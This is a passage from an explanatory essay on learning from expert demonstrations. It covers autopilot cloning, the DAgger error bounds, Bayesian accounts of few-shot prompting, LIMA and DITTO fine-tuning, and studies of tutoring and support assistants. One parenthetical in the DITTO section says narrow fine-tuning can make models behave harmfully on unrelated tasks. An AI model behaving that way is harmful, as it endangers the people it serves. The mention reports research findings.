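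The researchers built a separate autopilot from each pilot's data because the pilots flew differently. One might keep the plane level by adjusting the throttle and another by tilting the nose up and down, and an autopilot that mixed the two methods might have done neither properly. The researchers also divided the route into seven stages. For each stage, a successor to ID3 learned four decision trees, one each for the elevator (which tilts the nose), the rollers (which tilt the wings), the thrust and the flaps, for a total of 28 trees per pilot. Handwritten code switched from one stage to the next, which the researchers considered fair because they had told the pilots about the stages too.

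A simple rule learned from one pilot controls the elevator during takeoff. If the plane is moving and its nose is no more than 4 degrees above the horizon, the autopilot pulls the nose up hard. Otherwise, it holds the nose level. The autopilot reacts with the same delay as a person, so the nose ends up at about 11 degrees, close to what the pilot did. Autopilots with rules like these could fly the whole route and land.

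The learned autopilots even flew more smoothly than the pilots they had copied, which the researchers called the "clean-up effect." Pilots make unnecessary movements, and when their attention wanders, they let the plane drift and then have to correct it. The learning program removed branches of the decision tree that only a few such actions supported, much as Goldberg's equations averaged out the psychologists' bad days.

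Other results showed the limits of copying. One learned rule set the thrust according to the plane's speed. High thrust and high speed went together in the recordings because thrust makes a plane go faster, but the program only correlated settings with measurements and had no way to distinguish cause from effect. A rule like this can match the recordings almost perfectly and still be dangerous. If the plane slowed down for a reason other than reduced thrust, the rule might reduce the thrust just when the plane needed more.

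The recordings also left out something the pilots used. The researchers had advised them to keep an aiming point near the start of the runway in view as they descended. The simulator recorded the plane's position and motion, but not where the aiming point appeared on the screen. The program therefore had to land using other measurements that happened to vary with the aiming point's position on the screen. This is Bloomfield's problem of the missing attribute, although here the researchers knew about the attribute and had told the pilots to use it.

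The most practically important finding was that smooth pilots made poor teachers. They rarely got into trouble, so their flights contained few examples of how to get out of it. An autopilot that drifted off course would be in a situation its pilot had almost never shown it. The clean-up effect may have made this worse, because some of the awkward corrections the program discarded were examples of recovery. Bain and Sammut found that these clones could fail entirely outside the range of their training data. Michie later admitted that a related model of flying also lacked robustness.

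One remedy was to learn what the pilot was trying to achieve, as well as what she did. In Šuc, Bratko and Sammut, *Learning to Fly Simple and Robust*, pilots flew through eight square "windows" in the sky. The program learned how the plane's tilt related to the direction of the next window, instead of copying the pilots' stick movements. For example, the further left the window, the more the plane should bank left. The program also learned roughly how the plane responds to its controls, and used this to choose a movement that would produce the right tilt. If the plane drifts, the direction of the window changes and the same rule brings the plane back, even if no pilot demonstrated that correction.

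Šuc and colleagues generated 50 of these clones, of which only 27 flew the original route at least approximately. They took ten that had flown it perfectly and tested them in turbulence, which was absent from the training flights. All ten completed the route, though some missed a few windows by less than 100 feet. Eight also completed a new route with a climbing right turn that no pilot had flown. Learning goals made the autopilots much less fragile, but an expert had to decide which aspects of flight the program should try to control. This brought back some of the knowledge engineering that copying was supposed to avoid.

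### Why small errors grow

In 2010 the computer scientists Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a limit on how much worse than an expert a program that copies the expert can do in a long task. Suppose the program makes a mistake with probability *e* at each step while it is in situations like those in the expert's recordings. If the task has *T* steps and the penalty at each step is at most 1, the program's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most *e* × *T*². The limit grows with the square of *T* because a longer task has more steps at which the first mistake can happen and more steps left to go wrong afterwards.

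For example, suppose an autopilot has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step. In the best case, it recovers immediately. In the worst case, the first mistake puts it in an unfamiliar situation and it gets every later step wrong.

| Steps in the task | Expected wrong steps if it recovers at once | Expected wrong steps if it never recovers | Ross and Bagnell's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 1 |
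| 20 | 0.2 | 1.97 | 4 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 7.23 | 16 |

Doubling the length of the task doubles the number of wrong steps if the autopilot recovers from a mistake at once, and nearly quadruples the number if it never recovers. The limit is for the worst case, so an actual program may do much better. But the limit still explains why an autopilot can agree with its pilot on 99% of recorded actions and still crash.

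A year later, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation." The program first learns from the expert's recordings. Then it performs the task itself, and the expert says what she would have done in each situation it reached, including those it reached by mistake. The researchers add her answers to the original data, retrain the program, and repeat. The data then includes examples of how to recover from the program's own errors. In a car-racing video game, a program that only copied the expert kept falling off the track however many laps it was trained on, because the laps were so similar. With DAgger, it stopped falling off after 15 rounds of retraining.

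Clawdemy's *Cheatsheet*, a course summary on imitation learning, gives the usual comparison, in which mistakes grow with *e* × *T*² for copying and with *e* × *T* for DAgger. DAgger's slower growth depends on the expert being able to recover quickly from a single wrong action. If one mistake crashes the plane, her advice about the next step won't help. DAgger also needs more of her time, and she may find it hard to say how far she would move a stick that she isn't holding. McDermott would have recognized the procedure, because he had collected R1's exceptions by showing experts the orders it got wrong.

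Theory since 2024 has made plain copying look better in some settings and worse in others. Foster, Block and Misra, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), noted that the older limit treats the error rate per step as fixed, although a longer demonstration also gives the program more steps to learn from. They studied programs that learn by making the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and one policy covers every step, the chance that such a program departs from the expert anywhere in the task need not grow with the task's length. If that chance is 5% and every departure ruins the whole task, the program loses on average at most 2 steps out of 40, or 4 out of 80, so the loss grows in proportion to length rather than with its square. They also proved that, without further assumptions, methods such as DAgger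 cannot improve on this in general. But their result requires the expert's policy to be among those the program could learn. The autopilots of 1992 failed this condition, because no policy based on the recorded measurements could use the aiming point.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie reached a more pessimistic result for physical control in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025). When actions vary continuously, as the position of a control stick does, a program can come close to the expert's actions without ever matching them exactly. They proved that the resulting errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that naturally settles after a disturbance. The result applies to programs whose response changes smoothly with the situation and is always the same in the same situation. More complicated programs can avoid the problem.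 Simple ones can too if the expert's demonstrations are varied enough, but a very smooth pilot's flights are not.

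## How do a few expert examples change what a language model does?

The autopilots of 1992 learned from tens of thousands of recorded actions, but a language model can change how it answers after reading half a dozen examples. It doesn't have to learn the whole task from them, and mostly uses them to choose among behaviors it already has.

For instance, if GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, is given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian," it will most likely complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish." The examples show only that the next word should be a nationality, and the model had already learned Curie's in training. The argument that examples point a model to the right task rather than give it new information dates to 2021, according to *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026).

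### Examples as evidence about a policy

In training, a model predicts the next word better if it can infer what kind of document the text comes from, since a biography continues differently from a recipe. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) used the Curie example to argue that a model does the same with a prompt, inferring what the examples have in common and continuing accordingly.

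This Bayesian account treats the examples as evidence that shifts weight between hypotheses. When an organization supplies the examples, the hypotheses are the policies that could have produced them. Each policy's weight is its prior (the probability the model assigned to it before the examples) multiplied by its likelihood (how probable the examples would be under that policy). Dividing each weight by the total makes the weights add up to 1.

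Suppose a shop gives a model examples of its refund desk's decisions, and two policies could explain them. Under policy A, the clerk gives a refund if the customer bought the item within the last 30 days. Under policy B, the clerk gives a refund if the item is unopened. Time limits are common, so the model starts with a weight of 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B.

In the first five examples, customers return unopened items within a week and get their money back. Each of these refunds has a probability of, say, 0.95 under both policies, since clerks sometimes make mistakes. The sixth customer returns an unopened item after 60 days and also gets her money back. That refund has a probability of 0.95 under B but 0.05 under A. The seventh example is like the sixth.

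| Examples so far | Prior × likelihood, policy A | Prior × likelihood, policy B | B's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Five on which A and B agree | 0.696 | 0.077 | 0.10 |
| One more, on which they differ | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.68 |
| A second on which they differ | 0.002 | 0.070 | 0.98 |

The first five examples multiply both weights by the same number, so A remains nine times as likely as B. The sixth and seventh each multiply the odds of B by 19 (0.95 divided by 0.05). Fifty more examples like the first five would have left the odds unchanged. A shop that picks its examples at random could easily end up with only examples of that kind, because most returned items come back promptly and unopened.

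After six examples, both policies still carry weight in the model's predictions. If it averages the two policies' predictions by weight, it will refund the next late, unopened item about 66% of the time. The prior also matters a lot. If A had started with a weight of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the same seven examples would have raised B's weight only to 0.78.

Examples can't raise the probability of a policy whose prior is zero, because updating multiplies the prior. If the desk follows a rule to which the model gives no prior probability, the weight goes to the closest policy with a nonzero prior. Xie and colleagues had to assume that the model had learned the right concept, and Foster, Block and Misra similarly had to assume that a program could learn the expert's policy.

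### How well the account fits real models

Xie and colleagues proved that the right concept comes to outweigh the others as examples accumulate, but only for text produced by a simplified random process. The proof also requires each example to reveal more about the concept than is obscured by the unnatural transitions between examples, such as a jump from Einstein to Gandhi that a biography wouldn't usually make. They found the expected pattern in small models trained on artificial text. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof does not cover ordinary prompts.

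In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues tested the idea on real models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B. They chose five personas that the model would not normally adopt, such as a narcissist, and put up to 128 questions with the persona's answers into the prompt. As they added examples, the model's own answers changed slowly at first, then suddenly, and then leveled off. A Bayesian formula predicts this pattern when evidence builds up against a low prior. Their formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with data that had not been used to fit it.

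The researchers inferred the prior from the model's answers instead of measuring it separately, so the close fit mainly shows that the curve has the right shape. But they could move the sudden change earlier or later by adjusting the model's internal activity, which is some evidence that the model contains something like a prior. Their formula had to give later examples less weight than earlier ones. For example, if the seventh refund carried half as much evidence as the sixth, B would end at 0.90 instead of 0.98.

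The order of the examples is a more serious problem for the Bayesian account. A strict Bayesian would reach the same answer whichever refund came first, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a related requirement on models including GPT-4. If a model generates more data and then reads it back, its predictions shouldn't change on average, because the generated data contain no new information. The predictions drifted over long runs, and the researchers concluded that the Bayesian hypothesis was false.

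In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accepted that models are not exactly Bayesian and measured how far they deviate. They showed two Qwen models 256 random zeros and ones and compared the models' probabilities for the next digit with the exact Bayesian ones. The average gap was 0.020 bits for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger. These errors are very small compared with the one bit carried by a fair coin toss, so "approximately Bayesian" seems right for coin tosses.

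It seems less right for rules that combine several conditions. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, gave four models 100 or 200 examples consistent with only one rule in a known family. A perfect Bayesian who considered only that family would have classified every new case correctly. The models got 67% to 83% right, where guessing would get 50%. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to state the rule and applied their answers, accuracy fell to between 50% and 63%, partly because the models listed nearly every attribute as relevant. So a model can find a fairly good policy without being able to state it. Liu and colleagues also trained a smaller model on similar rules, and its accuracy on new rules rose from 64% to 98%, as one would expect if the training raised its prior for the right kind of rule.

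A model may also copy a nearby example. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separates this from combining information across the whole prompt, and its results suggest that learning from a prompt involves more than one ability. If the refund desk's model pays a customer because the last customer in the prompt got paid, its answer may match policy B by luck.

### Fine-tuning on a thousand examples

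Fine-tuning on a small set of examples also seems to work mainly by bringing out abilities the model already has. In the best-known case, *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on only 1,000 prompts and responses. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wrote or adapted the other 250. Crowd workers then compared the fine-tuned model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They rated its answer as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

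Zhou and colleagues took this as strong support for the "superficial alignment hypothesis," the idea that a model gets almost all its knowledge and capabilities from its original training, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. In tests on a smaller model, more varied prompts and better answers improved the results, but more examples of the same kind made little difference.

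Crowd workers may reward a helpful tone more than a correct answer, though. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that scores on standard tests of mathematics, coding and other skills kept rising as they added fine-tuning examples. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification." According to *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), the same work found that style and format stopped improving after as few as 100 examples. The 2026 paper found that a model with a billion weights likewise learned the form of an answer from a minimal set of examples, and that its reasoning improved later through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results.

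*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) also found a difference between manner and substance. Superficial changes made a model safer and less toxic, but left it well behind a fully trained model on mathematics and factual questions.

Part of this dispute is about what "superficial" means. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposed measuring it by the length of the shortest program that gets a given model to a given score. The program can contain compressed examples, a prompt or small changes to the model's weights. On grade-school mathematics, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, or roughly a short paragraph of plain text) raised Olmo3 32B's score from below 30% to 72.2%. Reaching 78.4% took about 151 kilobytes, some 275 times as much.

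Both sides were therefore partly right, because most of the improvement needed very little information but the last few points needed a great deal. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured only the size of the finished program, though, not the work of finding it. Even if a 545-byte program exists, a manager who picks four examples by hand may not come anywhere near it. Grade-school mathematics is also all over the internet, while an insurer's own rule about goodwill payments probably isn't, so examples of that rule have to supply more of the information.

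### A method for seven demonstrations

Ordinary fine-tuning on only a few demonstrations tends to fit those particular texts too closely. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, also known as "Show, Don't Tell," designed a method called DITTO for very small sets. It assumes that whatever the expert wrote is better than anything the model would write for the same task. With seven letters from the insurer's complaints handler, it would work like this:

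1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the seven letters.
2. Have the model write ten replies to each of the seven complaints, for a total of 70 drafts.
3. Pair each draft with the handler's reply to the same complaint and label hers as the better one. Nobody has to read the drafts.
4. Train the model on these pairs, making the better letter in each pair more probable relative to the worse one.
5. Have the updated model write new drafts, and repeat the process for a few rounds.

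In later rounds of DITTO, 70% of the pairs compare the expert's text with current drafts and 20% compare it with older drafts. The other 10% compare newer drafts with older ones, assuming the model has improved. Like DAgger, DITTO trains on the model's own attempts, but the expert doesn't have to respond to them.

Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on Mistral 7B, a small open model, with seven texts from each of 20 writers. GPT-4 judged which of two new texts sounded more like the writer. In a separate study, 16 people each wrote four demonstration emails and then chose between drafts without knowing which method had produced them. The table gives the share of comparisons that each method won.

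| Method | Emails and blogs | News articles | Study with 16 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO, Mistral 7B | 71.7% | 82.5% | 68.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, Mistral 7B | 56.8% | 73.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with examples in the prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with the person's own instructions | not tested | not tested | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with neither | 31.9% | 19.4% | 27.3% |

A small model with DITTO beat GPT-4 with the same examples in its prompt. GPT-4's texts still sounded like GPT-4, and changing the number of examples didn't help. Shaikh and colleagues suspected that its earlier training had given it a strong prior for its own style. This fits the refund calculation, where a prior of 0.99 made the same evidence much less effective. The participants' own instructions did slightly worse than their examples, although many participants were PhD students used to writing prompts. They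 may have had preferences they couldn't easily put into words, but the difference is too small to prove much with 16 people.

Much of DITTO's advantage came from writing new drafts in each round. When the researchers generated all the drafts at the start, its win rate fell from 70.1% to 57.3%. Going from one demonstration to three improved the win rate by about 12%, and going from one to seven improved it by about 15%. Giving demonstrations was also much more efficient than judging drafts. Training on 500 pairs of drafts that one of the researchers had labeled by preference did not match DITTO with four demonstrations.

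Both Mistral 7B and GPT-4 are far behind current models, and Shaikh and colleagues did not try DITTO on other model families. Its central assumption also gets weaker as models improve. If the model writes a clearer letter than the handler, DITTO will train it to stop. Some of the trained models lost other abilities too, and answered programming requests with "I have no idea how to write code." Switching off the added weights for such requests fixed this. (Narrow fine-tuning can have worse side effects, including harmful behavior on unrelated tasks.)

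### How many examples, and in what order

Most organizations just put examples in the prompt, but adding more doesn't always help. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025) studied this "over-prompting" by giving seven models up to 160 examples of software requirements. The models had to classify each new requirement as describing either what the software should do or a quality such as speed or security. GPT-4o and three others did best with about 5 to 20 examples, then gradually got worse. DeepSeek-V3 leveled off, and Mistral 7B kept improving. The smallest model declined from the start, probably because it couldn't handle long prompts, but that explanation is less convincing for GPT-4o, which accepts far longer prompts than these.

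Other studies found different patterns. In *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025), the performance of two versions of Gemini 2.0 leveled off at around ten examples of algebra problems and mostly got worse beyond 50. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B got sharply worse with a few examples and partly recovered with more. In *PhysFieldBench* (2026), two examples improved Gemini 3 Flash's results on six physics tasks, made no difference on four and worsened them on eight.

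The basic Bayesian account doesn't predict these declines, since more correct examples should make the right policy more certain. One likely cause is that models also pick up things the examples were not meant to convey. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) describes a French-to-English translation test in which a single example lowered GPT-3's score from 33.3 to 27.6, because some of the example's content carried over into the new translation. Ten examples brought the score back only to 33.4.

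The best number of examples can even depend on what the organization measures. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) had models grade the difficulty of texts. The first example for each level did the most to help them rank texts from easy to hard, and further examples didn't improve the ranking on average. But the models kept getting better at assigning the exact level as examples were added. Each added example also worsened the ranking of the longest documents and improved that of the shortest. So the same number is unlikely to suit both a shop with one-line refund notes and an insurer with three-page letters. Each would have to try several numbers on cases kept out of the prompt.

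The same examples can also produce different results when their order changes. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work in which reordering the examples took a model from excellent results to random guessing, though larger models generally varied less. They also cite evidence that models use information better when it is at the beginning or end of a prompt than in the middle. Chlon and colleagues found that averaging a model's probabilities over several orders gives better predictions than a typical single order. This takes more compute, because the model has to run once for each order, but no more expert work.

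### Which examples to choose

A program can choose different examples for each new case by searching a larger collection for ones similar to it. Tang and colleagues compared random choice with two kinds of similarity, one based on meaning and the other on shared words, with rarer words counting for more. Nearly all their models did best when examples were chosen by shared words. But *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success* (2025) reports that randomly chosen examples did at least as well as the most similar ones on each of seven reasoning tests. On one test, the score was 76.0 with random examples and 67.7 with the most similar ones.

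Choosing examples by similarity probably works better for sorting requirements than for reasoning, because requirements with nearly the same wording often belong in the same category, while mathematics problems that look similar may need different methods. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) also describes how examples chosen one at a time may each be relevant to the new case, yet together lack something needed to solve it. The remedy is to choose a set that covers all the necessary patterns.

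The refund desk could have this problem. If a customer returns an unopened item after five days, the most similar past cases will be other quick returns of unopened items, which don't show whether policy A or B is in force. That doesn't harm this customer, because both policies give her a refund. For a customer returning an unopened item after 60 days, the search has to find the few late returns in the collection. If the shop includes only five fixed examples in every prompt, some of them should be cases where plausible policies give different outcomes.

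### Do examples still help models that reason?

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and examples seem to help these models less on tasks they can work out for themselves. In *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, the first example raised the correlation between the models' ranking and the correct one by 0.080 when the models answered directly, but by only 0.016 when they used built-in reasoning. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked examples no longer improved the reasoning of capable models and mainly showed them what format to use. Weaker and older models still reasoned better with examples.

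Examples can still help newer models, though. The reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 also benefited from well-chosen algebra examples. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested more recent models on finding positions in networks of fruit names, with reasoning turned off or set low. Examples helped substantially, and GPT-6.1-Terra got more than 80% right with 32 of them. These results show that examples still help a strong model when it can't reason at length, but they don't show how much examples would help if it could.

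None of these tests measures how well a model follows one organization's private policy. A model that reasons well enough can solve an algebra problem without examples, but someone has to tell it or show it whether a particular shop refunds late returns. The small gains on readability and mathematics may therefore underestimate how much examples would help a model handle refunds.

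## Do examples get round experts' difficulty in explaining themselves?

An insurer that collects its complaints handler's letters doesn't have to ask her how she writes them. If her skill shows in the letters, a model could in principle learn it from them, and might even write the explanation that she can't give.

### Guidance written from experts' replies

In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on math tutoring. They used recorded chats between tutors and children in first to fifth grade, each ending with a mistake by the child. Each chat was paired with the reply the original tutor, a novice, had sent and the reply an expert teacher gave when earlier researchers asked how she would have responded. In one chat, a child said that Mike, who had 4 cookies and ate 3, has 10 left. The novice praised the attempt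 and gave the child a point, while the expert suggested drawing 4 cookies and erasing 3.

Cho and colleagues gave 320 of these chats to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to set out step by step how the experts decided what to say. One typical result had eight steps, such as acknowledging the child's effort and asking questions that lead the child to the mistake. Cho's team compared this guidance with a framework that Rose Wang and others had drawn from interviews with four expert tutors. Its three steps are to name the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind the strategy, each from a list of options. They also had GPT-4o write two other versions for comparison, one without seeing any chats and one based on the chats but with exactly three steps.

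GPT-4o then used each kind of guidance to reply to the mistakes in 122 new chats, and scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. In a second study, 456 people who had never tutored math read either one kind of guidance or none, then each replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored their replies for usefulness and caring, and Cho and colleagues subtracted these scores from the scores for the experts' replies to the same mistakes.

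| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies: points above no guidance | Novices' replies: points below the experts' |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.84 |
| Framework from interviews | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's, without chats | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's, from 320 chats, in three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's, from 320 chats, any number of steps | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The guidance from the chats did best in both studies, as long as GPT-4o could choose the number of steps. GPT-4o's replies scored 0.25 points higher with this guidance than with the interview framework, and the novices' gap to the experts narrowed by 0.52 points more. The novices' average was slightly above the experts', though the margin of error was about 0.7 points either way. Cho and colleagues concluded that the experts' replies contained knowledge the experts had not managed to express in interviews, as Polanyi would have predicted.

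### How much of it came from the experts?

The guidance GPT-4o wrote without any chats did about as well as the interview framework in both studies. So its original training already covered enough about teaching to match what researchers had got from four experts. Giving GPT-4o the chats raised the scores of its own replies by another 0.28 points.

Even that addition may depend on the model. When Cho and colleagues repeated the first study with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models from late 2025, guidance from the chats again beat the interview framework, but it was not significantly better than guidance the same models wrote without chats. With Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, the interview framework beat all the guidance the model wrote. As models improved, their general knowledge of teaching seems to have become as useful as the interviews, and then to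 have covered much of what the chats could add. That is plausible for teaching, which thousands of books and websites describe, but less likely for an insurer's own way of handling goodwill payments.

The interview framework was also a weak baseline. It lists ten strategies, from asking a question to giving a worked example, but doesn't say when to use each one, so it would give little help to someone who has never taught. Clark's surgeons gave much fuller accounts when interviewers asked differently, so a better interview, or just a better write-up of the same four interviews, might have closed the gap. The result shows that GPT-4o's guidance was better than this framework, but the paper's title claims much more than that.

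Most of the gain was in warmth. In GPT-4o's own replies, the guidance from the chats raised the caring score by 0.45 points over the interview framework, but raised usefulness by only 0.17, which could have been chance. For the novices, it raised caring by 0.82 points and had no significant effect on usefulness. Cho and colleagues traced the gain in warmth to the step that told tutors to begin by acknowledging the child's effort. About 60% of the replies they inspected opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try," compared with about 40% with the guidance written without chats. In the interview framework, encouragement is only one option among many.

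A company can learn that tutors should be encouraging without collecting 320 expert chats. Cho and colleagues also tested two general tip sheets on correcting students, from Georgia Highlands College and the University of Michigan, and neither differed significantly in overall score from the guidance drawn from the chats. The tip sheets produced replies that were at least as caring but less useful, by 0.4 and 0.6 points. The difference in usefulness is the paper's best evidence that the chats contributed something about teaching math. When GPT-4o could search all 420 available chats instead of reading 320, its guidance scored higher overall than both tip sheets.

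It isn't clear that the extra warmth would help a child learn. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) built a tool on the same interview research and tested it in live tutoring with 783 tutors and about 1,000 students. When tutors pressed a button, the tool suggested replies they could edit or ignore. Students whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to pass the short test at the end of a lesson, and the gain was 9 points for students of lower-rated tutors. The tool led tutors to ask more probing questions and to give generic praise, such as "Good job", less often. Wang and colleagues counted such praise as a low-quality response. The trial compared the tool with no tool, so it can't show whether GPT-4o's guidance would have done better or worse. But so far, only the framework that lost in Cho's study has evidence from actual lessons.

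### A model marking its own work

GPT-4o wrote the guidance and, in the first study, both wrote and scored the replies. To check its scores, Cho and colleagues had Grok 4 Fast, a model from another company, rescore the replies, with similar results. They also asked eight experienced student tutors to rate 40 of the replies. The tutors' average ratings and GPT-4o's scores had a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean they put the replies in the same order. The correlation was 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, so the scores are a weaker guide to the quality that matters most for learning.

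Model judges can also fail to follow the scoring criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test on medical conversations that reversed the meaning of a criterion and left everything else the same. A judge that followed the criterion would have reversed its verdict every time. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases when the model Gemma had written the reply, and in 32.2% when LLaMA had. In the tutoring study, GPT-4o scored the experts' own replies only about 0.04 points higher than its own unguided replies. Either GPT-4o was already as good as expert teachers at answering a child's mistake in a short chat, or the scoring missed much of what made the experts good. If the scoring did miss this, a high score is weak evidence that the guidance captured their tacit knowledge.

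### 320 chats are not a handful

Cho and colleagues also varied the number of chats from 1 to 320. With one to three chats, replies still scored higher than the original novices' replies, but their quality was unstable and at or below the experts' level. Since GPT-4o's guidance without any chats had scored about 0.4 points above the experts, a few chats apparently made the guidance worse. GPT-4o may have mistaken the quirks of two or three chats for general principles. With many more chats, quality rose and then leveled off.

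Each smaller set was drawn from the next larger one, so the results for one to three chats depend on which chats happened to remain. A teacher who deliberately picked three revealing chats might have done better. Still, the results suggest that an organization may fail to get an expert's unspoken method out of a few examples.

The study also differed from few-shot prompting because GPT-4o turned the experts' replies into written instructions and then worked from those. GPT-4o was in effect a knowledge engineer who never talks to the expert. Some knowledge may have been lost when it wrote the instructions. Liu and colleagues found that models classified new cases better when they worked directly from examples than from a rule they had stated themselves. Cho and colleagues did not test the experts' replies as demonstrations in GPT-4o's prompt, so their study can't show whether that would have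 worked better.

### Passing on skilled workers' habits

Customer support provides evidence from real work, with far more examples. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied technical support agents who used an assistant that suggested replies during chats. The assistant had learned from many agents' conversations, so nobody had to ask the best agents what they did differently. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review that covers an early version of the study, reports that it included 5,179 agents. The assistant helped newer and less skilled agents most and did little for the most skilled. An analysis of the conversations suggested that less skilled agents came to write more like highly skilled ones.

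This is roughly what one would expect if the assistant had learned the skilled agents' habits and passed them on. The less skilled agents may not have learned anything themselves, since their wording could be similar just because they sent the suggestions. This may not matter to a company that wants better replies. But the assistant had a huge record to learn from, and a person decided whether to send each suggestion. A company with forty good letters and no one checking the drafts has neither advantage.

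*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents in that study resolved more problems per hour, but that customer satisfaction and the share of problems resolved changed little on average. Ni and colleagues ran their own randomized experiment at Alibaba, with 5,940 customer service agents who had been in the job for less than a year. About half got an assistant, trained on service chats, that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. These agents used its suggestions in about a fifth of their chats. They identified problems 7.9% faster, and their ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale, but customers came back with the same problem within three days as often as before.

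As with the novice tutors, the manner of the replies improved more than the result. The chats a system learns from show how a skilled agent apologizes, but they may not show how she persuaded the seller to issue a refund. Ni and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish that this is why the result improved less, but it does suggest that an organization should check whether copied expertise solves more problems as well as whether customers like it.

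The agents with the highest ratings before the experiment got worse, with lower ratings and more customers coming back. Agents at Alibaba handle several chats at once, and using the assistant seemed to keep the top agents away from each customer for longer. The suggestions may also have interrupted their working rhythm. So an assistant that brings beginners closer to the average skilled worker can get in the way of people who are already skilled.

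### When the expert has to write down her reasoning

Examples avoid the need for explanation only if they consist of work the expert would have done anyway. But organizations often want to teach a model how to decide as well as what to write, so they ask the expert to add her reasoning to each example. This requires the kind of explanation that many experts in the 1980s were unable to give.

Zou and Xu (2026) argue in *BC Protocol* that experts who write out their reasoning alone leave out steps that seem obvious to them. Their remedy, which would have been familiar at Stanford in 1975, is to have the expert talk to a knowledge engineer who interrupts when a step is missing. The engineer should know enough about the subject to follow, but not so much that she fills the gaps herself without noticing. Zou and Xu tested this on judgments about fiction, such as how to arrange the characters in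 a detective story, with Zou as the engineer and Xu as the expert. They produced 20 pieces of written reasoning from recorded conversations, and Xu wrote another 20 alone on the same topics. Three models then scored all 40 blind on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What the models scored | From conversation | Written alone | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missing steps | 2.91 | 2.63 | no |
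| Unspoken assumptions made explicit | 2.85 | 2.88 | no |
| Natural reasoning, with hesitation and self-correction | 4.80 | 1.30 | yes |
| Information for its length | 3.02 | 4.07 | yes |
| Key claims tested by supposing the opposite | 1.50 | 1.20 | no |

The huge difference in naturalness is not very informative. Text scored higher on that criterion if it contained hesitation and self-correction, which people produce when they talk and remove when they write, and Zou and Xu deliberately kept these features when editing the transcripts. There was no clear difference on the two criteria that bear directly on their argument, missing steps and unspoken assumptions. The three models' judgements about missing steps barely agreed. The only participants were the two people who had invented the method.

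Both sets scored below 3 for completeness, where 3 meant the main line of reasoning was there but some details were missing. If those scores can be trusted, Xu left out steps in both conditions, and Zou's questions recovered few of them. The surgical research is much better evidence that experts skip steps. Zou and Xu also hadn't yet reported whether a model trained on the conversations does better than one trained on the solo writing, which is what a company would most want to know before paying for a second person.

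### Standards that change during grading

Someone also has to decide which examples are good. Experts might find this easy, since recognizing good work takes less self-knowledge than explaining it. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) observed nine people who build products with language models as they tried a similar task. They had to grade a model's attempts to pick out names of companies and other entities from tweets, and state their grading criteria.

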